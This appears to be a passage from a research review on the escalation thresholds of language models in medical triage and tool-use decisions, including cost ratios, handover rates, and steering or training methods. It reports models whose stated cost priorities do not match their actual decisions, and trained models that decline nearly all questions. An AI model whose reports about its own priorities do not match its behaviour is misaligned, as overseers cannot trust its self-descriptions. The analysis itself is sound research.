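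In 170 further cases, the agreed answer was either of two neighbouring levels, so a model's choice between them is evidence about its threshold. When their answers were acceptable, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent level 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini chose it 37% of the time.

For the ambiguous cases, Linzmayer and colleagues asked each model for a letter five times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings. No model came close to matching the physicians. Each model's answers would have had to move by an average of 0.8 to 1.0 levels, depending on the model. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because one physician asked the same question five times would probably repeat the same answer too. A pool of three leading models is a better counterpart to a panel, and its answers were closer to the physicians'. But more than half of the pool's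 answers agreed in 91% of the ambiguous cases, while the physicians agreed to a similar degree in only 8%. The pool also recommended care about a third of a level more urgent than the physicians did.

It isn't obvious that a chatbot should reproduce the spread in the physicians' decisions, because it would then randomly send some people to hospital and tell others with identical symptoms to stay at home. A consistent threshold is fairer, as long as the system doesn't present a close decision as an obvious one.

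Physicians can disagree about whether a patient needs emergency care because they have different thresholds or because they estimate the risk differently. Suppose five physicians see a message about a coughing infant and all estimate an 8% chance that the child needs emergency care. If their thresholds are 3%, 5%, 7%, 10% and 20%, three will recommend the emergency department and two will not. The vote is also three to two if they all have a threshold of 7% but estimate the chance at 2%, 4%, 8%, 10% and 15%. A question about the infant's breathing might settle the second disagreement. It would help with the first only if the answer moved the probability well away from their thresholds, because those physicians already agree about the risk.

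A small review suggests that the first kind of disagreement is common. It covered 20 cases with extreme disagreement. GPT-5.4 had been given the panel's ratings for each case, and had identified the crucial question and chosen a level. An independent emergency physician rated its account of the crucial question at least 4 out of 5 every time, but chose the same level in only 10 cases. In a case of possible exposure to a bat, the crucial question for both was whether the animal could have touched the person's skin, but the physician chose home care and GPT-5.4 chose the emergency department. Linzmayer and colleagues attribute such differences to "threshold judgment", but they could also reflect different estimates of how likely contact was. The physician also read GPT-5.4's account before rating it, which may have encouraged agreement.

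Other people's ratings can also shift a model's answers. In a separate test, Linzmayer and colleagues took 40 cases on which the physicians had been unanimous and gave GPT-5.4 made-up ratings that showed disagreement. The model recommended less urgent care in 6 of the 20 emergencies and more urgent care in 2 of the 20 home-care cases, though some of these errors might have occurred anyway.

Taking the panel's middle rating as the right answer gives a single answer to score against, but it also builds in the panel's own threshold. In the infant example where all five agree on the risk, the majority follows the middle threshold of 7%, which treats a missed emergency as about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. AcuityBench's physicians all specialise in emergency medicine, and 17 of the 20 work in urban emergency departments, so a panel of rural family doctors might well have a different middle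 threshold. When experts agree on the risk but split on the advice, a threshold can be right only relative to a stated view of how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. AcuityBench recorded the physicians' recommended levels without their probability estimates, so its ratings can't show whether a split comes from different estimates of the risk or different thresholds.

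## Experiments that infer a model's implicit threshold

The AcuityBench ratings don't show how a model's advice changes with the strength of the evidence, but experiments on language models can. Three groups ran such experiments in 2026, each looking for the strength of evidence at which a model escalates or acts half the time. Yamin and colleagues measure the evidence with probabilities that the model itself states, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju with an accuracy figure they put in the prompt, and Dong and colleagues with a value they compute by rule.

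### Cost ratios implied by decisions

Yamin and colleagues gave each description from the ChatGPT Health study to a model in two separate conversations. In one, they asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or a decision. In the other, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, and allowed only YES or NO. They did this for 1,248 variants of the descriptions and 18 configurations (six models, each at three levels of reasoning).

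A model with a sharp threshold would answer YES to every case it rated above the threshold and NO to every case below it. Real answers are less tidy, so the researchers fit a logistic choice model, a standard tool in economics. It treats the language model as if a missed emergency cost *M* and a false alarm cost *F*, and lets the chance of a YES rise smoothly with the expected saving from escalation. For a stated probability *p*,

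$$P(\text{YES}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[Mp - F(1-p)]}}$$

The model has a 50% chance of escalating where the two expected costs are equal, at *p* = 1/(1+*R*) with *R* = *M*/*F*. The same formula is normally used to calculate a threshold from a cost ratio, but these experiments use it to infer the ratio from the threshold.

The fitted costs are the two values that make the observed answers most likely. Suppose they are 18 and 2. The implied cost ratio is then 9 and the threshold is 10%, and the model answers YES to 27% of the cases it rates at 5% and 88% of those it rates at 20%. Costs of 1.8 and 0.2 would give the same ratio and threshold, but those shares would be 48% and 55%, so whether a case was above or below the threshold would make little difference to the answer. Because the ratio alone doesn't show this difference, Yamin and colleagues also checked how many decisions followed the rule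 "escalate above the implied threshold", and found that generally 80% to 100% did. Even 80% may not be impressive if a model gives most cases the same answer, because a rule that ignored the probabilities could then match just as many decisions.

Every default ratio they recovered favoured safety, moderately or strongly. The defaults differed considerably between models and between reasoning levels of the same model.

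### A cautious model and a product that missed half the emergencies

In the main analysis of 576 cases, the stated probabilities had areas under the ROC curve between 0.95 and 0.99. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other model families, given no instructions about priorities, caught 94% to 100% with false-alarm rates between 12% and 28%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals explains much of the product's undertriage.

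A high threshold can't fully explain the missed emergencies. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a system with an area under the curve of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% should catch about 85% of emergencies. Raising its threshold until it caught only 48% would cut its false-alarm rate to about 1%. ChatGPT Health missed far more emergencies than its false-alarm rate would predict, though the gap is much smaller when the borderline cases count as emergencies. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that the product may not apply a single consistent trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms.

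ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the product's more closely than those of any other model tested. But GPT-5-mini's recovered default favoured safety, meaning too many referrals over too few, so the product's opposite tendency must have come from somewhere else.

One possible explanation is the set of answers each test offered. Yamin and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about the emergency department, whereas the original test also offered the option of seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, the answer ChatGPT Health chose in all 33 of its misses. Dong and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities and generates no text. On a test of when to call a software tool, JEV had a criterion of −1.15 when it judged a single statement, which indicates a strong bias toward acting. Its criterion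 rose to +0.02 when it could choose between calling the tool, asking a question and declining.

A ratio that favours safety still describes a threshold on the model's own probability estimates. A model that escalates above 10% looks cautious, but if its probabilities are poorly calibrated, as most of these models' were, it may assign the man with asthma a probability of 8% and send him home. The ratio is also an average over 1,248 variants, so a failure on one illness hardly affects it. Of the product's 33 misses, 28 concerned asthma. OpenAI has not disclosed the product's instructions and safeguards, and the version Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available.

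The areas under the curve also need some caution, because the 64 emergencies cover only two illnesses and the 512 other cases are variants of 32 descriptions. An area of 0.95 therefore means that a model usually rated asthma and ketoacidosis above the other complaints in a small set. Including borderline cases and textbook emergencies gave areas between 0.88 and 0.94 at high reasoning.

The reanalysis gives good evidence that current models can rank these patients by urgency, but weaker evidence that a misplaced threshold caused ChatGPT Health's misses. Asking GPT-5-mini for a probability, a yes-or-no decision and a choice among the four levels for the same asthma attack would show how much of the difference comes from the answer options.

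### What models say about their own priorities

Asking a model for its cost ratio would be easier than inferring it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stated costs with its decisions on four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so the fit included a third cost, for deferring. The table shows how often the model's decision matched the one implied by its probabilities and each set of costs.

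| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for each patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

At minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs predicted its decisions less accurately than picking one of the three options at random, which would match a third of the decisions. For all four models, the stated cost of a missed diagnosis relative to a false alarm tended to be higher than their decisions implied.

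The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to score them. Some of the high scores may also be easy to get, because on certain tasks the models deferred almost every case, and a rule that always defers will match nearly all of such a model's decisions whatever probabilities the model gives. The prompt asked what the relative costs "should be", so a mismatch shows that a model's decisions don't follow the values it endorses, which is a different failing from being unable to describe its own behaviour. Either way, a hospital choosing a chatbot would find its stated priorities a poor guide to its advice.

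### Does the stated probability drive the decision?

The main objection to the method is that the number a model gives in one conversation may not drive its decision in another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, sets out two conditions that stated probabilities must meet to usefully explain decisions. First, once the stated probability is known, the decision should reveal nothing more about the patient's true condition. Suppose a model rates 100 patients at 20% and escalates 70% of those who have an emergency but only 40% of the others. Its decisions must then reflect something about the patients that the 20% leaves out. The paper found such a gap in the models it tested. Second, as Yamin and colleagues apply the condition, a higher probability should not make a model less likely to choose the diagnosis.

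Yamin and colleagues tested the cost ratios from the diagnosis study in several ways. Adding random noise that moved the stated probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio for ordinary decisions by at most 2.5%. Averaging five repeated answers instead of using one changed the ratios by less than 2%. When the prompt asking for the probability also specified the costs of each error, the ratios were broadly similar for three of the four models but differed more for Llama 4 Scout.

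These checks cover random error fairly well, although the noise in the headline result had a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, while a model's repeated answers to the same question typically differed by 9 to 11. The checks can't detect a consistent error. Suppose a model treats a missed emergency as four times as bad as a false alarm, so it escalates above a 20% chance, but always reports half the probability it acts on. Its decisions will switch at a reported 10%, and the fit will return a cost ratio of nine instead of four. Its answers will look the same as those of a model that reports the probability it acts on and escalates above 10%.

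Another result of the diagnosis study supports the objection. Including a model's stated probability in the decision prompt made the models more decisive, and for GPT-5 at high reasoning it raised the share of decisions consistent with a single set of costs from 74.6% to 100%. If decisions already depended on that probability, including it should have changed little. The number may draw the model's attention away from the symptoms, but either way the ordinary decision did not rest on that number alone.

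The implied ratio is therefore more reliable as a summary of a model's behaviour than as a measure of what it values. If the fitted threshold reproduces most of a chatbot's decisions, researchers can use it to predict which patients the chatbot will send to hospital. But to claim that the chatbot considers a missed emergency nine times as bad as a wasted trip, they need evidence that the probabilities it reports reflect its actual estimates.

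### The accuracy at which a model hands over

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measure a model's confidence threshold by giving it an estimate instead of relying on its own. In the first turn, the model sees a case, such as a loan application, and a note on how reliable a simple rule is for similar cases. For example, the model might read that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then predicts the outcome. In the second turn, it sees its prediction and either acts on it or hands the case to a person.

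The researchers used four tasks, involving loans, hotel bookings, toxic comments and film preferences, with 250 cases for each condition. They pooled the tasks and, for each model, fitted a straight line to the handover rates at different stated accuracies. The model's threshold is the stated accuracy at which this line crosses 50%. A model with a higher threshold hands over more cases. The last column of the table converts each threshold into a cost ratio, 1/(1 − threshold).

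| Model | Accuracy at which it hands over half the time | Implied cost of an error, in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

GPT-5-mini mostly acted unless the stated accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way prediction. A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line predicts handovers in more than half of cases even when the prediction is certain to be right, which no cost ratio can justify. Thresholds didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model handed over more than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini handed over much less than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

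A straight line is a crude summary because several models' handover rates went up and down as the stated accuracy rose. But every model handed over less at high accuracy than at low, and the differences between models are large.

The researchers also ran the method in reverse to infer each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the note, measured how often the model handed over, and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same handover rate. These self-estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's self-estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but for individual groups of cases they ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loan cases to 27 points too high on one group of comments.

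This step assumes that removing the note doesn't change the threshold. The diagnosis study gives a reason to doubt that, since models deferred less when they were shown an explicit probability. If the note has the same effect, a model without it will defer more often at the same level of confidence, and the method will underestimate the model's confidence.

### Evidence computed by rule

Dong and colleagues call their test FLIPACT. It contains 1,880 questions about whether using a tool is a wise choice in some physical situation. Each situation has a whole number for how far it is from normal, and each tool has a number for how far it pushes and in which direction. If the situation is at *v* and the tool moves it by *m*, the evidence for using the tool is

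$$E = |v| - |v + m|$$

A very dry room is at −2. A humidifier moves it by +2, back to normal, so the evidence is +2 and the right answer is "yes". In a dangerously wet room, at +3, the same humidifier makes things worse, so the evidence is −2. Language models assigned each tool's direction and strength, but the formula determines every answer.

The researchers then fit the share of "yes" answers with the same kind of curve that Yamin and colleagues use:

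$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(E-\tau)}}$$

The slope *a* measures discrimination, and τ is the level of evidence at which the model answers "yes" half the time. A positive τ means the model is biased against acting. Of the 44 open models tested, 21 had a well-determined τ with reasoning switched off, and τ was positive for 18 of those 21.

The models' answers don't look much like those of a system that requires a certain amount of evidence. The next table shows the median share of "yes" answers among the 21 models.

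| Evidence | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The share of "yes" answers jumps once, between evidence scores of −1 and 0, and is otherwise almost flat. The models' answers depended on whether a tool pushed in the right direction and depended little on how much it would help. At a score of 0, the tool overshoots and leaves the situation no better, but the models endorsed it about as often as a helpful one. For nine of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached half, so τ is where the fitted curve would cross that level. Dong and colleagues therefore advise using only the sign of τ and the ranking it gives. The handover thresholds above 100% should be treated the same way.

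### Caution or a preference for "no"

A model may say "no" to using a humidifier because it is cautious or because it tends to say "no". Dong and colleagues distinguished the two by also asking reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" favours using the tool. A cautious model says "no" to the original question and "yes" to the reversed one, while a model that merely prefers "no" says it to both. If τ is measured as reluctance to act under both wordings, the average of the two values gives the threshold on the evidence, and half their difference gives the preference for "no".

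| Model | τ, original wording | Threshold on the evidence | Preference for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Nearly all of Qwen3.5-9B's apparent reluctance is a bias toward answering "no", although on the original wording it looks more reluctant than Qwen3-14B. Four of the 16 models tested this way showed this pattern. The other 12 remained reluctant after correcting for this bias. JEV is also reluctant, with a τ of +1.35, and it can't be biased toward a particular word because it doesn't answer in words.

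The same problem could affect the medical results. In all of Yamin and colleagues' decision prompts, YES meant going to the emergency department, so a model biased toward answering "yes" would appear to weight safety heavily. Asking instead whether the patient can safely stay at home would be an easy way to test for this.

Turning on reasoning also changed the threshold. It lowered τ from +2.67 to +1.57 in Qwen3.5-27B, making the model more likely to act, but raised it slightly in Qwen3-32B. A measured threshold is therefore specific to the model and its settings.

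### Temperature

Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. It changes the probability of each word without changing what the model has learned, so one might expect it to adjust the threshold. Cacioli preregistered this prediction and tested it on three small models that answered factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The study treated a correct answer as the signal to detect, and measured evidence by the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer.

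As temperature rose, the criterion moved steadily towards caution and the area under the ROC curve increased by 0.07 to 0.15. A pure threshold control would have left the area constant. The larger area doesn't mean the models were more accurate at high temperatures. One of them answered 59.2% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest. Higher temperatures change the answers and spread out their log-probabilities, which makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart by log-probability. An auditor therefore can't trace a system's ROC curve by raising the temperature, and thresholds measured at different temperatures may not be comparable.

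Cacioli also compared a model with its version before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The two versions had similar discrimination on one measure, but their criteria were 0.48 apart, which Cacioli takes as a sign that instruction tuning mainly shifts the criterion. However, the areas under their curves were 0.77 and 0.84, with confidence intervals that don't overlap, so discrimination seems to have changed as well. The study is indirect evidence about advice because its models never chose between acting and escalating.

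### Comparing the methods

| Study | Source of the evidence measure | Kind of threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | The model's stated probability | Need | The decision may rest on something else |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | An accuracy figure in the prompt | Confidence | The figure may itself change the decision |
| Dong and colleagues | A rule | Need for an action | Few real decisions have evidence that a rule can compute |

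For medical advice, the paired queries of Yamin and colleagues are the most practical choice. They need no access to the model's internals and work on any set of written cases. They also need no reference standard, because the fit compares a model's decisions only with its own probabilities. FLIPACT shows that they should also include a reversed wording and a plot of the share of escalations at each level of evidence. The plot would show whether a threshold exists before anyone reports one.

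### Does one threshold carry across domains?

Dong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a model is generally cautious. Within FLIPACT, the criterion is a stable trait. Its values from two halves of the test agree almost perfectly, and models that accept more harmful actions also accept more needless ones. But the criterion mostly didn't carry over to other tests of when to act, given the near-zero correlations already described. Discrimination did carry over, with FLIPACT's slope correlating at about 0.7 with d' on three of four other tests among 18 models.

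With only 18 models, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.5 in either direction, so the results rule out a strong link but not a moderate one. For the test of when to call a software tool, the correlation also depends on which models are included. It is −0.46 with a looser inclusion rule and −0.29 with a stricter one.

The handover study also suggests that a model's threshold can differ between tasks. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six models moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, every model handed over most of them, with or without the note about accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B handed over 68% of the dilemmas while predicting 61% of them correctly, although its threshold of 56% on the other tasks implies that it should have handed over fewer than half. GPT-5-mini's large errors about its own accuracy might have a similar explanation. If it has a lower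 threshold for handing over comments than loans, assuming one threshold for both will make the difference look like overconfidence about comments.

GPT-5-mini is also the only model that both the handover study and the triage study tested. Of the eight models in the handover study, it handed its predictions to a person least readily, yet on medical cases its default favoured sending patients to the emergency department. These results are compatible because the first concerns the model's confidence and the second the patient's need, but a general label such as "cautious" would describe the model poorly. Anyone who wants to know how readily a chatbot shows a crisis line has to test it on conversations about suicide, because its threshold for chest pain may be quite different.

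## Experiments that move the threshold

A developer who finds a chatbot's threshold in the wrong place can move it in four ways: state the cost ratio in the prompt, train the model, alter its internal activity while it runs, or ask it for a probability and apply a cut-off outside the model. The change should shift the criterion by the right amount without affecting discrimination.

### Stating a cost ratio in the prompt

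In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues added a plain-language instruction to the decision prompt, stating how bad a missed emergency is relative to an unnecessary referral. They tried seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, then inferred the ratio implied by the model's answers using the same method they had used to infer its default.

GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the requested ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, the implied ratios of GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed, staying high even when the prompt asked them to avoid unnecessary referrals. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less than asked, especially at the extremes. If a hospital asks for 100:1 and the model behaves as if the ratio were 30:1, its threshold is about 3% instead of 1%. Stating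 the probability threshold directly gave similar results, so the difficulty probably isn't converting a ratio into a threshold.

For GPT-5-mini with reasoning, stating a ratio of five or ten increased the share of emergencies sent to hospital by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold alone would normally raise both rates. Perhaps few non-emergencies fell between the old and new thresholds, or perhaps the instruction also made the model's decisions more consistent with its probabilities. When borderline cases counted as emergencies, the share of emergencies sent to hospital rose by about 30% and unnecessary referrals rose slightly.

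Results were less reliable on the four diagnosis tasks. Yamin and colleagues specified the costs of a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral, and measured how far the implied cost ratios moved from the default towards the target. Most moved towards it, but GPT-5's moved away in 12.5% of settings at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's did so even more often. GPT-5's ratios at minimal reasoning tended to stop short of the target, while Llama 4 Scout's tended to overshoot it. Shifts away from the target were more common for the cost ratio of missed diagnoses to false alarms, which matters most for escalation, than for the cost of deferring.

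The researchers also put the correct probability in the prompt, which should improve decisions without changing the threshold. They predicted the benefit for each model and task by assuming that the model's implied costs would stay the same. The predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual benefit (r = −0.26) because the implied costs changed. A developer who gives a model better risk estimates therefore needs to measure the model's threshold again.

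A prompt that doesn't mention costs can also change how readily a model escalates. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) gave ten ChatGPT models 45 real patients' symptom descriptions. One prompt told the model to reason as experienced people do under uncertainty, by recognising a familiar pattern and mentally testing the action it suggests. Accuracy on patients who needed only self-care rose from 13.4% with a plain prompt to 29.8%. The overall figures imply that accuracy on the other 32 cases fell by less than one percentage point, so the models didn't simply recommend self-care to everyone more often. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the study can't show whether the prompt is safe.

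### Combining costs with reasoning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested cost statements and reasoning separately and together. They told the model in the prompt that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as handing the case to a person, which makes the right confidence threshold 75%. They counted how often the model made the choice with the lower expected cost, given the accuracy figure in the prompt.

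| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost statement, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost statement only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor a stated cost helped Qwen3.5-9B much on its own. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it hand over fewer cases, and it kept some it should have passed on. With both changes, it could use the cost in its reasoning. Each change helped GPT-5-mini separately, and their combined effect was only slightly larger than the sum of the two. OpenAI doesn't let users turn this model's reasoning off completely, which may explain why stating the cost helped on its own. Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was on the wrong side of the threshold, although the prompt gave both numbers needed to calculate it.

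Models seem to do much worse when they have to judge their own reliability. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) asked 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science. They allowed the models to answer "I don't know" and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which was up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right averages −9.1 per question, while a model that always declines scores 0.

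Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards right answers but gives no more credit for declining than for being wrong. The triage models may have been easier to steer because "go to the emergency department" is an ordinary answer, whereas "I don't know" is a refusal to give one. Some of the 11 models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also several generations old, so newer ones may respond better.

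### Training on worked calculations

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected-cost calculation. If the prompt gives an accuracy of 91% and a cost ratio of four, the model learns to write that the error rate is 9%, that the expected cost of acting is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 times the cost of a handover, and that acting has the lower expected cost. Training covered three of the four prediction tasks and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model chose the option with the lower expected cost in 98% to 100% of cases, including 100% on film preferences, the task left out of training.

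When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. The threshold is 50% at a cost ratio of 2 and 98% at a ratio of 50, so at either ratio, any figure in that range leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, close to the made-up figures, and the score dropped to between 48% and 68% on a choice between two options. The model had learned to use an estimate of its accuracy but couldn't produce a good one. A chatbot assessing a patient would have the same problem, because nobody tells it how likely an emergency is.

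In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models to estimate the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. In a separate conversation, they described the same student and the costs, and asked for both a probability and a decision. For example, if unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support when the probability of dropout is above 9.1%, a threshold the prompt never stated.

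Before training, when asked for only a short answer, the models contradicted their stated probabilities in a quarter to half of their decisions. They also changed their probabilities when given the costs, typically by 16 to 24 percentage points more than chance variation would explain. The cost of missing a dropout does not affect how likely the student is to drop out. A model that raises its estimate because a miss is costly, and then applies a lower threshold for the same reason, counts the cost twice.

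The training examples paired each model's original probability with the decision that followed from it. Models trained to give short answers made fewer errors, and for five of the six, the error rate in new subject areas was within three percentage points of its usual level. But they got 16% to 43% of decisions wrong when the test presented the costs in a form left out of training, such as bets or certain versus uncertain payments. Training on full written calculations cut errors below 2% for the three strongest models on familiar wording, but on unfamiliar forms, three of the six models did worse than their untrained versions did when asked to reason. A hospital that describes its priorities in its own words therefore can't assume that a trained model will follow them.

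If the prompt leaves out one of the costs, the model can't determine a threshold and should name the missing information instead of deciding. When asked for short answers, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for one model and at least 93% for the other five, but the trained models still made the wrong decision in 12% to 27% of the cases that had all the information. Yamin and colleagues got better results by dividing the work between two models. The first checks whether both costs are present and passes complete cases to the second, which only decides. This arrangement was the most accurate for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of cases handled correctly from start to finish.

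None of this training corrects a bad probability, since the model learns to act consistently on the estimate it already has.

### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues set a confidence threshold without showing the model any calculation. During reinforcement learning, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns more than declining when

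$$q - \lambda(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 therefore sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 10 sets it at 91%.

On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a small model trained with no penalty for wrong answers got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never declined. Models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 got fewer than 2% wrong, but declined 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle. A likely reason is that, at this penalty, answering loses points on average until the model is right more than 95% of the time, and a model that stops answering early in training gets no further practice. The model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of easy puzzles at one point in training but later recovered.

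On competition mathematics problems, a larger model's share of wrong answers fell from 11.4% with no penalty to 2.75% with a penalty of 10. The share of problems it declined rose from almost none to 34%, so it gave up about three right answers for each error it avoided. That trade is worthwhile at a penalty of 10 but would not be at a penalty of 1.

This method produces a different model for each threshold. The researchers also trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. Across the range of penalties, the share of problems it declined varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. An operator who needs an adjustable threshold would therefore have to keep several models or set the threshold some other way.

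### Changing the model's internal activity

A developer with access to a model's internals can change its threshold without altering the prompt. Dong and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it answered "yes" to their tool questions with that when it answered "no", and summarised the difference as a direction. Adding a fixed amount of that direction to the model's activity as it runs, a technique called activation steering, makes the model more likely to act. They then trained an unsteered copy of the model to give the same answers as the steered one, a process called distillation, which made the change permanent.

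The table shows results for four distilled models on questions that were not in their training data. The slope measures discrimination, and a positive τ means reluctance to act.

| Model | τ, before → after | Slope, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 → −2.11 | 0.47 → 0.55 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 → +0.86 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 65% → 70% |
| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 → +0.30 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 59% → 61% |
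| Mistral-Small-24B | above +3 → +0.19 | 0.59 → 0.42 | 59% → 62% |

The criterion moved a long way, but no slope changed significantly. The evidence that discrimination stayed the same is weaker for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, whose estimates are too uncertain to rule out a meaningful change. The researchers also chose the steering strength partly by checking that discrimination stayed close to its original value, which made this result more likely. Six other tests of when to act provide stronger support. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and test that the researchers could score, and the area under the ROC curve changed by less than 0.02 on the five tests where they could calculate it.

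Whether balanced accuracy rose or fell depended on the model's starting threshold, as signal detection theory predicts. Where the two distilled Qwen models started with a high threshold for acting, accuracy mostly rose, by up to about five points. Where a model started with a low threshold, accuracy usually fell by up to four points or stayed about the same, though Mistral-Small-24B lost about ten points on one test. That model was already acting in nearly every case where it should, so the shift only added false alarms.

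The direction of steering has to be chosen for each task. Dong and colleagues evaluated five models on five tests, and steering the models towards acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and test. When they used 50 labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength, only one combination got worse. Where the answer was a single word, adding a constant to that word's score worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations and is much simpler.

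On the researchers' own yes-or-no questions, most of the shift from distillation was a stronger preference for the word "yes", since it reversed when "yes" meant not acting. But some of it seems to concern acting itself, because on two tests without yes-or-no answers, two distilled models moved further than copies trained only to favour "yes". Training on the correct answers had a different effect. It moved τ close to zero, but it also improved discrimination and raised accuracy on the researchers' own questions by 17 to 24 points. The gain in discrimination didn't carry over to the other tests.

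Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, reports a case in which steering appeared to damage discrimination. Given photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes, the system flagged only 10 of the 37 unsafe ones, with no false alarms. Zhou derived a "fear" direction from unrelated emotional photographs and added it to the model, which then flagged 28 of the 37. Adding a random direction had no significant effect. With the fear direction, the criterion fell from +1.35 to −0.16, but d' also fell, from 1.52 to 1.03.

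The drop in d' is less certain than it looks because the starting value depends on a false-alarm rate of 0%, which Zhou had to correct before calculating d'. Under the same correction, one false alarm among the 28 other buildings would have put the starting d' at about 1.03, the same as after steering. It is safer to conclude that steering increased the number of unsafe buildings caught by 18 and the number of false alarms from 0 to 10.

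### A cut-off outside the model

In the fourth method, the operator asks the model for the probability of an emergency and applies a cut-off to the answer, without changing the model. Yamin and colleagues suggest fitting the cut-off on cases that local clinicians have reviewed. Suppose the clinicians review the ten invented cases in the table, listed from most to least worrying, and consider a missed emergency five times as bad as a false alarm. In each row, the last three columns show what happens if the service escalates that case and every case above it.

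| Case | Stated probability | Emergency? | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | yes | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 30% | yes | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 15% | no | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 12% | yes | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 8% | no | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 6% | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4% | no | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3% | no | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 2% | no | 0 | 5 | 5 |
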